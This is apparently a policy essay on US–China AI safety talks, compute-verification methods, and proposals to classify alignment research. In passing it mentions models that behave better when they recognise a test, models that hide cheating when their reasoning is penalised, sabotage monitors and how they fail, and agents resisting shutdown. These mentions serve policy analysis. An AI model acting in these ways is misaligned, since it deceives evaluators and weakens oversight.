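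Xi and Trump discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and that Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation. The account doesn't describe the meeting as a session of the AI dialogue.

Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in major military actions. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents next plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

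The officials may have met without publicity, or the session may have been postponed. A short delay would have little effect on research, since nobody had announced a joint project for the session to approve.

| Contact | Public result | Did technical knowledge change hands? |
|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, from 2023 | Joint statements | Possibly in conversation, but the statements contain no methods |
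| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Separate summaries | None reported |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Promises to publish safety frameworks | No Chinese framework on METR's list by the end of 2025 |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | Lists of research priorities | Very little |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | Surveys of the evidence | Only published research |
| Trade talks, September 2026 | Confirmation that the two sides discussed AI | None reported |
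| Washington summit, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | None reported |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Agreement on human involvement in military decisions | None reported |

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a domestic agreement rather than a US–China one. Gan says that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it and accepted four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties for breaking the agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the companies will in effect police themselves.

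No Chinese company signed, and none of these accounts mentions a duty to share research. The companies could still choose to publish any useful findings from audits, such as which controls tend to fail.

The Accord also sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's race model, requiring each company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. A common limit on capability research lowers it to 4%. These numbers come from a hypothetical scenario, but the size of the difference explains why some people want research on how to verify compliance with such a limit and want China involved.

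### What meetings can tell us about safety

Diplomatic records can show that officials met, what they said in public and whether they brought technical staff, but they are poor evidence of whether any AI model became safer. If the two governments exchanged testing practices and fewer Chinese models helped with hacking a year later, new Chinese regulations might have caused the improvement, or developers might have copied a published American method without hearing about the talks.

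Success can also go unnoticed. If an American expert persuades a Chinese developer to disconnect its training runs from the internet, this may prevent an accident, but nobody will announce that it did. Safety knowledge can still spread after a failed summit because researchers go on reading each other's papers.

Better evidence would be a test protocol that both countries use, with results from each, or a developer's record of what it changed after a meeting. A long series of friendly statements without either would suggest the talks are useful mainly for diplomacy.

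### Proposals for joint work

Many Americans who favour technical exchange want to start small. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan called this "selective sharing", and Matt Sheehan suggested exchanges on how to build secure sandboxes, test for loss of control, and evaluate models that behave differently when they notice they are being tested, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

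Proposals rarely say who would pay or what each side would have to disclose. The table gives a plausible version of five of them.

| Subject | Participants | What each side reveals | Main safeguard | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Universities, chip engineers, government laboratories | Ways of checking a claim | Open code and trials on ordinary equipment | Each side pays its own team |
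| Common test protocols | Government testers and institutes | Testing procedures | Private test questions | Existing testing budgets |
| Joint red-teaming | Testers from both countries | Techniques for attacking models | Only open-weight models already released | Governments or foundations |
| Shared computing cluster | Academics and a neutral host | Experiments run on the cluster | Small size and a log of every job | Governments jointly |
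| Tools for pacing AI development | Developers and governments | How much computing goes into AI research | Shares rather than totals | Governments at first |

The US and China could use a simple common protocol to test whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Each country's testers would run every task twice, once as an obvious test and once disguised as ordinary work. If a model broke the rules in 2% of obvious tests and 9% of disguised ones, the testers would know that the obvious tests understated the danger. Both countries could publish the difference between the two rates and keep their tasks secret.

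Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, supports joint red-teaming. According to ITIF's summary, he argues that the two countries can cooperate on joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing without having the same laws, and he compares this to American and Soviet work on nuclear safety. He also expects joint work to reduce duplication, which it would if both countries are still looking for the same weaknesses. But some duplication is useful, because two teams that test a model separately may find different flaws.

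The law is a bigger obstacle to a shared cluster than the cost. Renting a hundred older AI chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.75 million a year, a trivial sum for either government. But on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. A cluster in Singapore that Chinese researchers could log into might need an exception to the rules. The two sides could avoid the problem by running the same code on their own chips and comparing the results, but they would lose the chance to learn from each other through daily contact.

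The pacing proposal comes from *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In this kind of development, AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. Verification research is a large part of this proposal too, because a government could use such tools to check that a rival had slowed down before slowing its own developers.

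Chinese proposals focus on rules and procedures. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants contact points for incidents and regular discussions between officials and technical experts, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). His colleague Zhou Bo would like common rules if possible. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

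Yuyuan Tantian puts grading AI risks ahead of incident reporting, because two countries that define a major risk differently can't coordinate their responses. Agreeing on grades would require some technical exchange. To decide whether an agent that resists shutdown is a more serious case than one that reaches the internet, officials would have to ask how testers detect each behaviour and how often they get it wrong. Yuyuan Tantian also wants consequences for failing to report an incident and more countries involved in the discussion, both of which American officials are likely to resist.

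Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could start building trust and institutions if Washington moved slowly. California might do this by organising university research, but it couldn't lift federal export controls or share the results of federal tests.

### Checking how a data centre uses its chips

Verification research has a Cold War precedent, which Brundage and Werner recommend as an inspiration. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they argued for years about whether anyone could measure the explosions accurately enough. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The scientists had to take readings close to the explosions without learning how the bombs worked, so the two countries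 agreed on the equipment beforehand. The treaty came into force in 1990.

An AI version might test a claim such as "this data centre used no more than 25% of its computing power for AI research last month, and the rest to serve customers".

1. The data centre keeps a log of what each group of chips did in every hour. It immediately gives inspectors a fingerprint of each log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the log later.
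2. At the end of the month, the inspectors choose some of these hours at random.
3. The operator loads the chosen logs and the data needed to repeat the work into a sealed computer inside the building.
4. The sealed computer compares the logs with their fingerprints and repeats a piece of the work. It then reports only whether each check passed.

The inspectors never see the model or its training data. The number of checks they need depends on how much cheating they want to catch. If a fraction f of the hours has a false log, the chance that n random checks catch at least one false log is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

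| Share of hours with false logs | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

A large data centre needs hardly any more checks than a small one. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on their design and the order of the calculations, so rerunning honestly reported work may not give exactly the same result. If 1% of checks on such work failed for this reason, 598 checks would produce about six false alarms. If the inspectors allowed larger differences, a cheat could try to keep false results within the allowed range. Chinese and American engineers would have to solve this together, because the method has to work on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's.

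A harder problem is telling training apart from serving customers. In much of today's training, a model produces many answers and then learns from their scores. In a log, producing these answers looks a lot like producing answers for customers. One possible solution is to measure how much data leaves the building, since only the customers' answers are sent out. Another is to limit how quickly groups of chips can exchange data, which would hinder large training runs more than it would hinder serving customers. Researchers could test both on small, ordinary machines with an open-weight model.

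Each country would build the program from the published code itself and check that the two copies match. Reading the code wouldn't reveal a flaw planted in a chip, so each side could also supply its own sealed computer and accept a result only when both computers produce it.

Bounties would give outsiders a reason to look for hidden flaws. If 20 independent teams each had a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one found it would be 88%. The real chance would be lower, because teams trained in the same methods tend to miss the same things. A spy agency that discovers a flaw would probably keep it secret rather than claim a million-dollar bounty. The project could partly make up for this by having each country's best engineers take turns hiding a training run while the other side looks for it.

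Each side would have different things to protect.

| Information | Who would worry most | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Model parameters and training methods | American developers | The sealed computer stays in the building and reports only passes and failures |
| Customers' data | Developers in both countries | The operator wipes the computer after each inspection |
| Number and quality of chips | The Chinese government | Inspectors receive shares of computing, not totals |
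| Layout and security of the building | Both governments | Trials take place in a small building made for the purpose |
| Military work | Both governments | The agreement covers only declared civilian sites |

The third protection conflicts with the purpose of the check. Inspectors who don't know how many chips a data centre has can't be sure that the logs cover all of them. They could compare the logs with the building's electricity use, but that would reveal roughly how many chips it contains, and so how well American export controls are working. Beijing might accept that disclosure for a trial building and refuse it everywhere else.

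The method also can't detect undeclared data centres. Governments would still need satellites and other intelligence to find those. A successful project would therefore make an agreement on pacing easier to check, but it wouldn't make secret development impossible.

### Objections to talking

American sceptics worry that China would use technical talks to find out what American laboratories can do. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who handled export controls in Beijing, thinks China runs the same risk and that the United States should take advantage of it. Chow reported that she told an Asia Society event in July that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

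Remarks like these give Chinese laboratories good reason to send diplomats rather than engineers. This is less of a problem for a verification project than for a general discussion, because the two sides can agree in advance on what the equipment will reveal.

Another American fear is that China would trade safety promises for access to technology. So far that hasn't happened. The Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said the H200 was still the best Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence. Chinese sceptics see the timing as evidence that Washington wants both to manage the dangers of AI and to hold China back, and Bessent says more or less the same in public.

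People in both countries also suspect that talk of safety is meant to slow them down while the other side gets ahead. An American can point to Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate, cited by China Daily, that leading Chinese models trailed American ones by only about 3% on benchmark scores in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. With a gap that small, the United States could lose its lead during even a short pause. But nothing the two governments have agreed to limits the speed of development. Sheehan's exchanges on sandboxes and testing wouldn't limit it either, since each country could adopt better practices without waiting for the other.

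James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, has a different objection. When asked at the Brookings event whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI, he answered, "The short answer is no." He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control negotiations require. He thinks standards, principles and guidelines are more realistic subjects for talks.

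His point about data is a good argument against negotiating a treaty now, but also for joint verification research. In 1974 the Americans and Soviets agreed on a limit before they agreed on how to measure it, and the treaty did not come into force for 16 years. If engineers start work on the measurements first, they might shorten that delay for a future treaty.

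## Proposals to classify alignment research

Joint verification research would require American and Chinese engineers to discuss their work with each other. Some American plans for advanced AI would instead move researchers into secure buildings, where they could discuss their work only with colleagues who have security clearances. These plans rarely single out alignment research, but several would make it secret because alignment researchers would work in those buildings too.

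### Who has proposed secrecy

The best-known plan comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on alignment at OpenAI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would run a national project to build superintelligence. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location.

His chapter *Lock Down the Labs* calls for protecting model weights and "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs behind new models. He thinks the secrets could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger, and that someone could pass on the main recipe in an hour-long call. He wants all research staff to work under constant monitoring in a SCIF, a sealed facility for handling classified material. He makes no exception for alignment researchers, although he wants developers to devote a large share of their computing power to alignment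 at the most dangerous stage.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The recommendation asks for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for the project to get top priority for supplies. Despite the name, it doesn't mention secrecy, nor does it mention alignment. In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken also compared the project to the Apollo programme, which did much of its work in public. When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government, and that the risks would have to be confronted along the way.

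*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is closer to Aschenbrenner's view. It describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" and examines how the government could protect frontier research from Chinese spies. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* focuses on model weights and proposes keeping them in fortified data centres.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, imagines how such secrecy might work. After China steals model weights, the government tightens security at the leading American company. Everyone working on its models needs a security clearance within two months. Some foreigners lose their positions, as do people sympathetic to AI safety, because officials fear they might leak. A spy who isn't Chinese keeps sending secrets to Beijing, while Britain's AI institute knows nothing about the newest models.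 The public first learns from a leaked memo that one of these models may be misaligned. The scenario doesn't recommend these measures, but it shows how security against spies could also remove people who would raise the alarm.

| Text | What it would protect | Effect on alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Weights and algorithmic secrets | Secret, because all research staff work in secure facilities |
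| Review Commission, 2024 | Nothing specified | Not mentioned |
| *America's Superintelligence Project*, 2025 | Frontier AI research | Probably secret if frontier laboratories do it |
| AI Frontiers | Mainly weights | Could stay public |

The US government can treat safety research as a matter of national security without classifying it. DARPA's *AI Forge Report* (2026) describes a Pentagon programme on interpretability, robustness against attack and AI control, which means limiting the damage a misaligned model can do. The programme is meant to encourage universities, AI companies and the government to exchange people and ideas. Involving universities would be hard if most of the research were classified.

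### What American law restricts

US export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods, but they have large exemptions for published information and fundamental research. Research counts as fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish and share its results widely and have accepted no restrictions on those results for commercial or security reasons. The rules even treat a draft as published when its authors send it to foreign co-authors intending to publish it.

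Unpublished technology has no such protection. If an engineer in San Francisco explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats the conversation as an export to China, known as a deemed export. It requires a licence only if sending the same information to China would require one, and the rule doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States.

Most ordinary AI code can go to China without a licence, unless it has a military use or the recipient is on a restricted list. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on its main trade blacklist, the Entity List, in January 2025. That month it also issued a rule controlling the export of the most powerful closed models' weights, but not of safety methods. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

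A 1951 law also lets the government keep inventions secret. Defence agencies can examine patent applications, and the patent office can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if doing so might harm national security. The order lasts a year, and officials can renew it. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received such an order for an encryption device he had invented at his university. Officials withdrew the order within months, after protests. The law covers only inventions that someone tries to patent, so it can't stop a laboratory from publishing research it hasn't tried to patent.

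Nuclear weapons data falls under a much stricter rule. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about designing nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 a judge used the law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule violates the right to free speech. Congress would have to pass a new law to extend the rule to AI, and that law would probably face the same free speech challenge.

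Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's own alignment research normally falls outside it. But a company that joins a Manhattan-style project would sign a contract, which could give the government enough control to classify that research. The Review Commission's proposal for contracts could therefore lead to secrecy even though it contains no secrecy requirement.

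### An alignment paper with a Chinese co-author

If researchers at an American AI company wrote a paper with a professor at Tsinghua University on detecting models that sabotage safety tests, American law would apply different rules to different things they might exchange.

| What the Americans share | Likely result under US law |
|---|---|
| A draft that both sides intend to publish | Outside export controls |
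| Private training code, sent to the professor | Covered by export controls, though it usually needs no licence |
| The same code, if the co-author works at Z.ai instead | Needs a licence |
| An explanation of the code to a Chinese employee in San Francisco | Deemed export, usually without a licence |
| A patent application for the method | The government could order secrecy |

The "born secret" rule doesn't apply to any of these.

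Suppose the company's lawyers remove ten training settings from the paper to keep them from competitors. The company can still send the professor the paper, but the settings are now unpublished technology, so it has to check the export rules before sending them. Keeping research private for commercial reasons can therefore subject it to export controls that don't apply to open research.

The exemption for fundamental research also no longer applies if the Pentagon pays for the work and reserves the right to block publication. *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (Zhu, 2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, describes a rule proposed by the White House budget office in May that could sharply restrict federally funded research with China. A Senate bill introduced the same month would prohibit certain collaborations of this kind, according to AIP's *Securing Innovation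 and Research from Adversaries Act of 2026* (2026). Such measures would affect universities more than companies that pay for their own research. They would stop the joint work without making results secret, so Chinese researchers could still read what American researchers publish.

As of early December 2026 there is no public US law or rule that classifies alignment research as a subject. The budget office's rule was still a proposal in late August, and the Senate bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January. Congress has considered other measures:

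- A programme to revive the China Initiative, an earlier campaign against technology theft, was advancing in May and had put university researchers under renewed scrutiny, according to Ritti (2026), in *House bill brings fresh debate over trade secret theft in academia*.
- Obernolte's office's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft bill from June, has a section on research security that includes audits of temporary fellows.
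- A House committee unanimously backed a bill to punish foreigners who extract "key technical features" of closed American models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models*. It is aimed at people who copy models, not at researchers who publish.
- Latta, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed protecting companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about AI security risks, which would make some sharing easier.

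### Chinese limits on sharing

The Tsinghua professor must also follow Chinese rules. China's law on state secrets, revised in 2024, covers scientific and technological secrets. Its categories are broad, and people who handle such secrets need permission to travel abroad. A researcher may not know beforehand whether officials will consider a result sensitive, which is a reason not to share it.

China also requires a licence to export technologies on a government list. In 2020 the government added some AI technologies to the list, including personalised recommendation and certain voice interfaces. A separate export control law covers technical data and, like the American rule on deemed exports, can apply when a Chinese organisation gives controlled technology to a foreigner. Neither measure mentions alignment, but alignment code could be hard to separate from the code of a listed product.

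Data can be harder to send than a paper. Companies need a security review before they transfer "important data" abroad, and what counts as important depends partly on the industry. If a foreign journal asks for data that a professor collected with government money, he has to give the data to his university before publication. Real conversations in which users tried to misuse a chatbot would be valuable to American safety researchers but would also raise privacy questions.

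The most important rule for warnings, introduced in 2021, requires a company that learns of a security flaw in its software to report it to a Chinese ministry within 48 hours. It also bars people who find flaws from giving unpublished details to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. A Beijing tester who found a way to break the monitoring software around a Chinese model might therefore be unable to warn the British AI institute until the flaw became public, though the tester could tell an American company about a flaw in that company's own product.

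An inventor must get a security check from the Chinese authorities before seeking a foreign patent on something invented in China, and the United States has a similar rule. If the professor and the Americans invented their method together, they might need approval from both governments.

These rules haven't stopped Chinese researchers from publishing dozens of safety papers a month, or Chinese companies from releasing model weights. They probably have more effect on personal contact and on the sharing of data and information about software flaws. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Such advice discourages the visits through which researchers pass on know-how that papers don't capture.

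### A lead as time for safety

Supporters of secrecy argue that alignment research can reveal how a company trains its models and so help China improve its own. Aschenbrenner points out that safety researchers invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which then made chatbots commercially successful.

He also argues that a lead gives the United States time to be careful, which would make secrecy about capabilities a safety measure. He imagines American developers delaying their most advanced systems by six months to do more alignment research. They could do this with a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead they would be afraid to stop.

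The American lead in late 2026 is about three to seven months by public measures, so a six-month delay would use up most or all of it. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. The gap could be small because the secrets leaked, as he feared, or because Chinese researchers made the same discoveries themselves. Secrecy would have helped only in the first case.

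He accepts that strict security would slow American research but argues that progress at 90% speed is better than having China steal everything. This makes more sense for capabilities, where the United States benefits from being ahead, than for alignment, where it gains nothing when Chinese systems are more likely to escape control. If secrecy about alignment delayed China's next model by two weeks but slowed American alignment research by 10%, then over a year the United States would gain two weeks of lead and lose about five weeks of alignment work.

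Aschenbrenner's main historical example has the same weakness. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. A German physicist, Walther Bothe, then measured graphite incorrectly, and the German project chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed the German bomb, though historians dispute how much the error mattered. Even if he is right, the mistake helped the Americans because it kept a weapon from working. But if a Chinese laboratory wrongly concludes that its monitoring system works, it may go ahead with a dangerous model, so an American result that could have corrected the mistake would be worth publishing.

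### What secrecy does to safety research

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, used to think openness would make the AI race worse, but he explains in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* why he changed his mind. He now expects rivals to race almost as hard as they can whatever American companies announce, and China to learn what is happening through spies. He points out that the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while it was still secret from Congress.

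He is most worried about how few people would check the work. In a secret project, a few dozen people might be responsible for judging whether the newest AI is aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that its makers believe is aligned, though he isn't confident in this.

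Outsiders can sometimes find errors in a secret design, as happened with the Clipper chip. The US government introduced this encryption device in 1993, intending it to let police read messages with a court's permission. Its encryption method was classified. A year later Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher who had received a test version, showed how users could keep the encryption while blocking police access. The case supports giving outsiders something to test, though Blaze found the flaw without knowing the classified method.

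Secrecy can also slow the researchers who remain. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that much alignment research consists of trying things on the most capable model available and seeing how it responds. Under strict security, fewer people would have access to that model, and those with access would have to wait for approval to run experiments or use new tools.

Classification would force many researchers to leave, because American security clearances normally require citizenship. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but the requirement would exclude many of the others, and some of those excluded might take their knowledge to Chinese laboratories. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in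 California, lost his clearance in 1950, went to China five years later and helped build its missile programme.

Outside evaluators would have the same problem. METR and Apollo Research could continue only with security-cleared staff, and the government could stop them from publishing their findings. A secret project could appoint its own critics instead. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of new models, and a separate team to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. This would give critics more power than most outside evaluators have now, but there would still be only a few of them, and Chinese developers would learn nothing from their work.

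### Secrecy that companies choose

Companies and research groups already keep some alignment work private without a government order. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, decided in 2018 to keep most of its new alignment research secret by default, partly because it feared the results would help others build more capable AI. Two years later it said this research had largely failed. Outsiders couldn't have caught mistakes in the secret work, though it might have failed even if it had been published.

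Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. The company itself therefore separates the safety research it publishes from the capabilities research it generally withholds. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI, and that it had become harder to publish work that might help competitors or make Google's model look bad. Google DeepMind still publishes a good deal of safety research. As with the redactions in outside reviews, outsiders often can't tell whether a company withheld something for commercial or security reasons.

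### Publishing safety results and protecting the rest

Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which companies protect their model weights but open much of their safety work to outsiders. They would publish how capable their best internal models are and why they consider them safe. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to those models to look for misalignment. Employees could criticise the company's safety arguments in public without asking permission. He estimates that this would put between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models.

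He thinks China would gain little, because it would already have learned most of this by spying and because arguments about safety don't help anyone build a model faster. The first reason is weaker if American security improves. Chinese developers would also learn from capability scores how far ahead the Americans were, which could make a close race more dangerous. In July 2026 his group went further and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

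California already has a modest version of a split system. A state law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. Anyone, including Chinese developers, can read the rest.

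Model weights are easy to separate from papers, because a file of trained parameters is never a safety result, but deciding what belongs in a paper is harder.

| Safety result | What the company could publish | What it might withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Penalising a model's written reasoning teaches it to hide cheating | Everything another developer needs | Almost nothing |
| A monitor catches most attempts at sabotage | How often it fails and how the company tested it | The exact instructions that an attacker could study |
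| A new training recipe makes a model more honest | Honesty scores before and after | The data and settings, which are most of the method |

The split works well for the first two results. With the third, a company that withholds the recipe promotes its result without giving others the method, and a company that publishes the recipe may reveal part of how it trains its best models. Officials would have to decide such cases one by one. They would probably withhold too much, because they would be blamed for a leak, while few people would hear about an accident that publication could have prevented.

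A time limit on secrecy could help with the hard cases. A company could publish a warning or an account of a mistake immediately, but hold back a training recipe for six months. It would then have to publish the recipe unless an outside panel agreed to a longer delay. Six months is about as long as the current American lead. Chinese developers would still get the recipe, though possibly too late to use it on the model they were training when the Americans discovered it.
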